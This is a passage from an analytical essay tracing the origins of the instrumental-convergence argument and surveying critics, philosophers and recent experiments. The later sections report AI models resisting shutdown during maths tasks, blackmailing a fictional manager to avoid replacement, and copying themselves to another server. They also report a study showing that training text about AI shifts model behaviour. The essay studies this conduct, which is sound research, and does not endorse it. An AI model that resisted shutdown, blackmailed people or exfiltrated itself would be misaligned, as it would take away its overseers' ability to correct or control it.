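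Still, Yudkowsky had read one of the main candidates. An appendix on relevant literature lists nine entries under fiction, including Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, which appears without comment. This is the best-documented contact between a major candidate and an early statement of the general claim. Hogan's officials fear that a computer might somehow evolve a survival instinct, and Yudkowsky responds to that kind of fear with a reason. The novel may well have helped to raise the question for him, but it can't have supplied the answer, since Hogan's scientists program the instinct into the machine.

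In his October 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Yudkowsky wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people often mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He objected that a story is not evidence of what would happen, because its author chooses the events, and that it narrows the discussion to whatever the author imagined.

In the essay, Yudkowsky rejects fiction as evidence, but not as a source of ideas. He could have got the idea of convergent subgoals from a novel and, without contradicting himself, denied that the novel was any reason to believe it.

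### What Omohundro drew on

Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* a month after that essay. His paper neither credits fiction nor argues against it. It builds on expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s to describe rational choice under uncertainty and economists still use. Omohundro derives the drives by asking what a rational agent of this kind would do if it could also modify itself.

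His acknowledgements are more revealing, because he thanks Yudkowsky and Drexler, among others, for discussing the ideas with him. The paper opens with a chess robot, an example that may have passed from Minsky to Drexler to Omohundro. But chess had been the favourite example in AI since Turing's day, and Omohundro could easily have chosen it himself. Even if the example did come from Minsky, it reached Omohundro through conversations between researchers rather than through fiction.

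### Borrowing, derivation or shared reading?

There is strong evidence that researchers borrowed the idea of a servant that dangerously carries out a badly chosen wish, since Wiener and Minsky openly used old tales to explain it. The evidence is weak that researchers borrowed the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to survive and gather resources. They cite no comparable source for it, and the stories they are known to have read don't make that general claim.

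The lack of citations to fiction is weak evidence by itself that researchers didn't draw on it, because researchers in this field had a reason to play down their reading. A reader commenting on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a history of the subject, asked for Vinge to be described as a professor of computer science, explaining that people dismiss AI risk because it sounds like science fiction. An author with the same worry might leave a novel out of the references.

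The argument is so short that it is easier to believe the researchers derived it independently. Minsky started from a theory of goals and subgoals, Yudkowsky from a similar theory, and Omohundro from expected utility, and each needed only a step or two more to reach the argument. The general idea also existed outside AI and fiction. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people always seek more power because they can't otherwise secure what they have. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined "primary goods" as things a rational person wants whatever else he wants. But Omohundro had discussed his ideas with Yudkowsky, so the three researchers' work can't count as three separate discoveries.

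Some of the researchers had read the same fiction. Minsky was a friend of Harrison's, advised Kubrick and wrote an afterword for Vinge, and Yudkowsky recommended Vinge and Hogan. This shared reading explains well why the same few machines keep turning up as examples. It is a weaker explanation for the argument itself, because millions of people read these books and watched *2001* without concluding that a chess program might try to stop people from switching it off.

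The most plausible account combines the last two. Fiction made defiant machines familiar and gave researchers something to explain or correct, but the explanation came from theories of goals and choice. This account is better supported for Omohundro and for Minsky's remark about chess than for Yudkowsky, who had certainly read a novel about a computer with a survival instinct.

Dated drafts and letters would be the best way to check this. The case for influence would be much stronger if Yudkowsky's notes or mailing-list posts from before 2001 discuss Hogan's computer first and convergent subgoals afterwards, and weaker if they begin with goal systems and bring in the novel later as an example. An odd plot detail that reappears in the researchers' work would also be evidence of influence. The closest example so far is the chess-playing robot that attacks whoever tries to turn it off. It appears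 in Minsky's cut chapters and again in Omohundro's papers, but nobody seems to have established whether Omohundro had read those chapters.

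## Is the argument itself a fiction, and what do today's AI models show?

Several critics think Omohundro and Bostrom's argument makes the same mistake as the films, by giving machines a survival drive that only evolution produces. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Citing HAL and Skynet, they complained that science fiction treats it almost as a natural law that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive.

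### A drive that only evolution produces

Zador and LeCun think people expect AI to seek dominance because they generalise from themselves. Humans evolved from primates that used intelligence to gain dominance, so the two seem to belong together. But intelligence is only the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and the goal has to come from elsewhere. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

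The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case in 2018 in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He thinks people who fear a robot uprising confuse being smart with wanting something. In his view, a designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

These are good objections to Skynet, and to HAL insofar as he dreads death. They are much weaker against Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis also denies that intelligence supplies a goal. He and his critics disagree about what follows once a machine has a goal. Even a shmoo that wants to be eaten has a reason, derived from that goal, to stay alive until someone eats it.

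In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun also quote Asimov's First Law as a sign that he understood intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. The law is an awkward example for them, because in "The Evitable Conflict" Susan Calvin derives the Machines' self-preservation from it.

### Russell's coffee robot

When LeCun shared the article online, Stuart Russell and several other researchers argued with him about it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy Markov decision process in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best policy includes pressing the button because, as Russell put it, the robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He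 pointed out that the model contains no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

In terms of the earlier formula, Russell's robot loses nothing by pressing the button, so *c* is zero and any risk of shutdown is enough to make it press. Zador's main objection was that any robot that isn't omnipotent has a lot to lose by killing people, since they may retaliate. An omnipotent robot would have gentler options, such as a force field around its switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

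The two sides were mostly discussing different things. Zador, LeCun and Pinker deny that machines will have an evolved drive to survive. Russell agrees, but says machines will still have a reason to survive, because surviving helps them achieve their goals.

LeCun said he understood the derivation perfectly well, and gave five replies to it:

- The robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
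- Nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Designers would keep a way of adding new terms to the objective when something went wrong.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses.
- A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win, given similar computing power.

The first is an exception the argument already includes. The other four are about whether people could prevent or contain the danger, and none of them shows that a goal without safeguards would be harmless. LeCun compared leaving out the safeguards to building cars without brakes. He also mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a powerful system.

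Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the debate, suggested that a 99.9% chance of solving such problems would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout often sided with Russell and Bengio, but thought the debate was confused enough to disorient a newcomer.

A similar disagreement appears in Quanta Magazine, where the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton sides with Russell. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks a system can care about its survival only if its own activity keeps it in existence, as a living cell keeps rebuilding itself. On his view, survival can't be a subgoal, because such a system would put its own existence ahead of other people's tasks.

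Di Paolo may well be right about what caring requires, but Russell's coffee robot only has to pick the action with the highest score, which doesn't require caring about existing. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects more directly that people sent to fetch coffee don't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop them. She therefore doubts that intelligence works the way the argument assumes.

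### Goals that end when the machine is off

The philosopher Maarten Boudry also attacks the derived version directly in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*. He blames the habit of projecting animal instincts onto machines, but grants that the argument needs no malice or emotion, only a little means-end reasoning.

He objects in Human Progress that the argument uses the word "goal" too loosely. A chess program "wants" to win only within one game, or even one move, and no chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver mate. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every chess program is already like Omohundro's robot. But an ordinary chess engine considers only the board, so its behavior doesn't show what a robot would do if it could foresee a shutdown and do something about it.

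Boudry recommends making every goal conditional, so that a machine pursues it only while running and always subject to further instructions. Designers could also set the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way, which would have the same effect as the penalty for tampering in the earlier worked example.

Omohundro could accept all of this, since he said the drives appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The disagreement is about how easy it is to counteract them. Developers train a language model on examples and rewards instead of writing its final goal as a formula with a clause about shutdown. They or its users then give it instructions in ordinary sentences, so experiments are needed to find out whether a sentence like Boudry's would work.

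### What philosophers have narrowed

Several philosophers have questioned the general claim. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and picks her desires at random. Each set of desires assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. He proves that in a single decision between any two acts, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. So if her only options are to stay on or shut down, she is equally likely to prefer either.

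This seems to contradict the worked example, in which nearly every task favoured disabling the switch, but the goals are different. The machine had to carry out each of those tasks itself, so a shutdown meant failure. Sia's desires cover everything that might happen, including after she is gone, and half the time she will prefer the world without her. The general claim is safer if we restrict it to goals that require the agent's own continued work, which still include most of the jobs people would build a machine to do.

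Gallow does find three biases, the first of which is towards acts that leave less to chance. Sia may love or hate a certain outcome, but her view of an act with many possible outcomes is an average of her likes and dislikes, so it tends to fall in the middle. Predictable acts are therefore more often her favourite, and also more often her least favourite. In one illustration with three acts, the chances of her choosing them are 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias doesn't particularly favour survival, because keeping a disruptive new agent running may leave more to chance than shutting it down.

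Gallow's other two biases are towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. The second resembles what Turner and colleagues proved, though he warns that having more choices isn't the same as surviving or gaining resources.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to its goals, because by then it no longer has that goal. The argument works best for an agent that simply drops a goal. It seems less convincing when a machine can see somebody coming to reprogram it, since it still has the old goal while it decides whether to stop them.

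Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the argument. He models agents with random goals making choices in a decision tree, and finds that power is a convergent goal under several definitions. However, an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals. For instance, whether a fleet of ships or a laboratory would give a machine more power depends on what it planned to do with them. Tarsney thinks convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

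Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers what happens when someone requests a shutdown. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. In the same way, a machine might generally prefer to keep running and still stop on request, either because it cares about what people want or because it takes the request as a sign that something is wrong.

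Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to a machine and stopping is worth 0, but the machine also gives weight to people's welfare. After an urgent request to stop, it estimates a 20% chance that carrying on will cause harm worth −10. Carrying on is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the machine should stop. If it gave no weight to people's welfare, it would infer from the request only that someone was about to interfere. Thorstad says that anyone who expects machines to be that indifferent, even when catastrophe threatens, needs a separate argument for that.

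Thorstad makes a related objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which extends Turner's method to machines in unfamiliar situations. They assume that a machine is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. He replies that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

The argument's proponents still defend it. *Instrumental Convergence*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, holds that a superintelligence would want to survive "even if it has no innate self-preservation instinct". Critics object that real agents care about many things. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have anything from a hundred to millions of strange goals, but they don't think this would make it safer, because none of those goals would be best served by people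 who are alive and free.

### Models that kept working after a shutdown notice

Thorstad describes the most comprehensive test so far, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. They gave thirteen leading language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. Schlatter's team counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

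The team then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction made clear that compliance mattered even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

A team at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions could remove the behaviour entirely in three leading models. According to Thorstad, it was enough either to tell the models how to carry out the shutdown or to explain that the developers were going to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

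Thorstad thinks these results provide little evidence about catastrophes. Nobody would have been harmed in the mathematics test, it was a single study of a single task, and most of the trouble after the first instruction came from Grok 4. These objections are reasonable, but the high rates among the most capable models are still what the convergence argument would lead one to expect, and Grok 4's behavior shows that a plain instruction to allow shutdown doesn't always work.

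Anthropic's tests of its Claude 4 models were more dramatic. The model worked as an email assistant in an invented company, where it could read in the messages that a manager was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. It threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested the scenario on models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 80%. Instructions not to behave like this made it less common but didn't stop it. Most of the models tested still sometimes used blackmail when an email stated that the replacement would pursue the same goal.

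In July 2025, Hinton told an audience in London about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. Quanta Magazine compared his account with transcripts of a test by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The testers had instructed the model to promote renewable energy and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then learned from a company email that its shutdown would end this work, and exactly how it could copy itself.

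The instructions told the chatbot to care about renewable energy, not about staying on, so the article isn't quite right to conclude that it didn't care about being shut down until a human told it to. If it copied itself to serve the energy goal, its self-preservation was derived from that goal. The test is still contrived, because the instruction that "nothing else matters" removes the competing goals that Mitchell and Thorstad expect to restrain a real agent.

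### Reasoning, habit or imitation?

These results have at least three possible explanations. The models may reason about what they need to finish a task. They may have a trained habit of getting past obstacles, or they may imitate stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.

The first two are hard to tell apart. Developers reward models during training for solving problems, so a model can learn to work around whatever interrupts it. It may then treat a shutdown notice like a broken file or a missing password, without predicting what would happen if it were off. Hayes's supervising computer in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* behaves like this when it repairs every fault in the widget machine, whatever the cause.

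| Result | Reasoning from the task | Habit of finishing tasks | Imitation of stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| High resistance in the middle of mathematics problems | Fits: shutdown leaves problems unsolved | Fits | Fits less well, since the setting has little drama |
| Very little resistance when shutdown takes priority over everything else | Fits, if obeying becomes part of the goal | Fits, if the model has also learned to follow clear instructions | Possible, if the instruction suggests an obedient character |
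| No resistance when a more capable system will take over | Fits, if the new system will finish the job | Doesn't follow from habit alone | Fits less well, since replacement is a familiar reason for a machine to rebel |
| Blackmail even when the replacement shares the goal | Fits only if the model doubts its replacement | Fits poorly | Fits well |

In the last two rows of the table, a model told about a better replacement gave up its mathematics problems without resistance, while models in the invented company sometimes used blackmail even though their replacement would carry on the same work. Reasoning from the task explains the first case better than the second, and a survival instinct would explain only the second. The two experiments used different models and instructions, but the contrast suggests that the office plot itself influenced the models' behavior.

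No single explanation has to cover every case. The mathematics results look like reasoning or habit, and imitation is more plausible for the blackmail.

### Learning from stories about AI

Boudry thinks imitation better explains the blackmail. He notes in Human Progress that nearly every detail in the emails pointed towards blackmail, and that sympathetic colleagues wrote about the shutdown as if a friend were about to die. Language models are very good at continuing a story, so he thinks it would have been surprising if the model hadn't produced a desperate attempt to save its own "life". He still considers the behaviour a good reason not to give such a system access to email and bank accounts.

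However, Boudry traces the blackmail to text about scheming humans rather than scheming machines. A model could have learned it from thrillers and news reports, without stories about AIs like HAL. To find out whether descriptions of AI affect a model's behavior, researchers have to vary how many of them it sees in training.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

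These models were small by current standards, and the documents weren't novels or film scripts. But the experiment shows that documents about AI can change how a model behaves, so it is plausible that fiction has helped cause some of the behaviour it described. If so, stories about machines that accept being switched off might have the opposite effect.

A model could also learn to resist shutdown from nonfiction, since the internet contains Omohundro's paper, decades of arguments about it and transcripts of the shutdown experiments. Besides learning from *2001* that computers plead for their lives, a model trained on all this could learn from Omohundro that a chess robot has a reason to resist. If it then blocked its own shutdown and explained that it had a task to finish, it might be imitating explanations in its training data.
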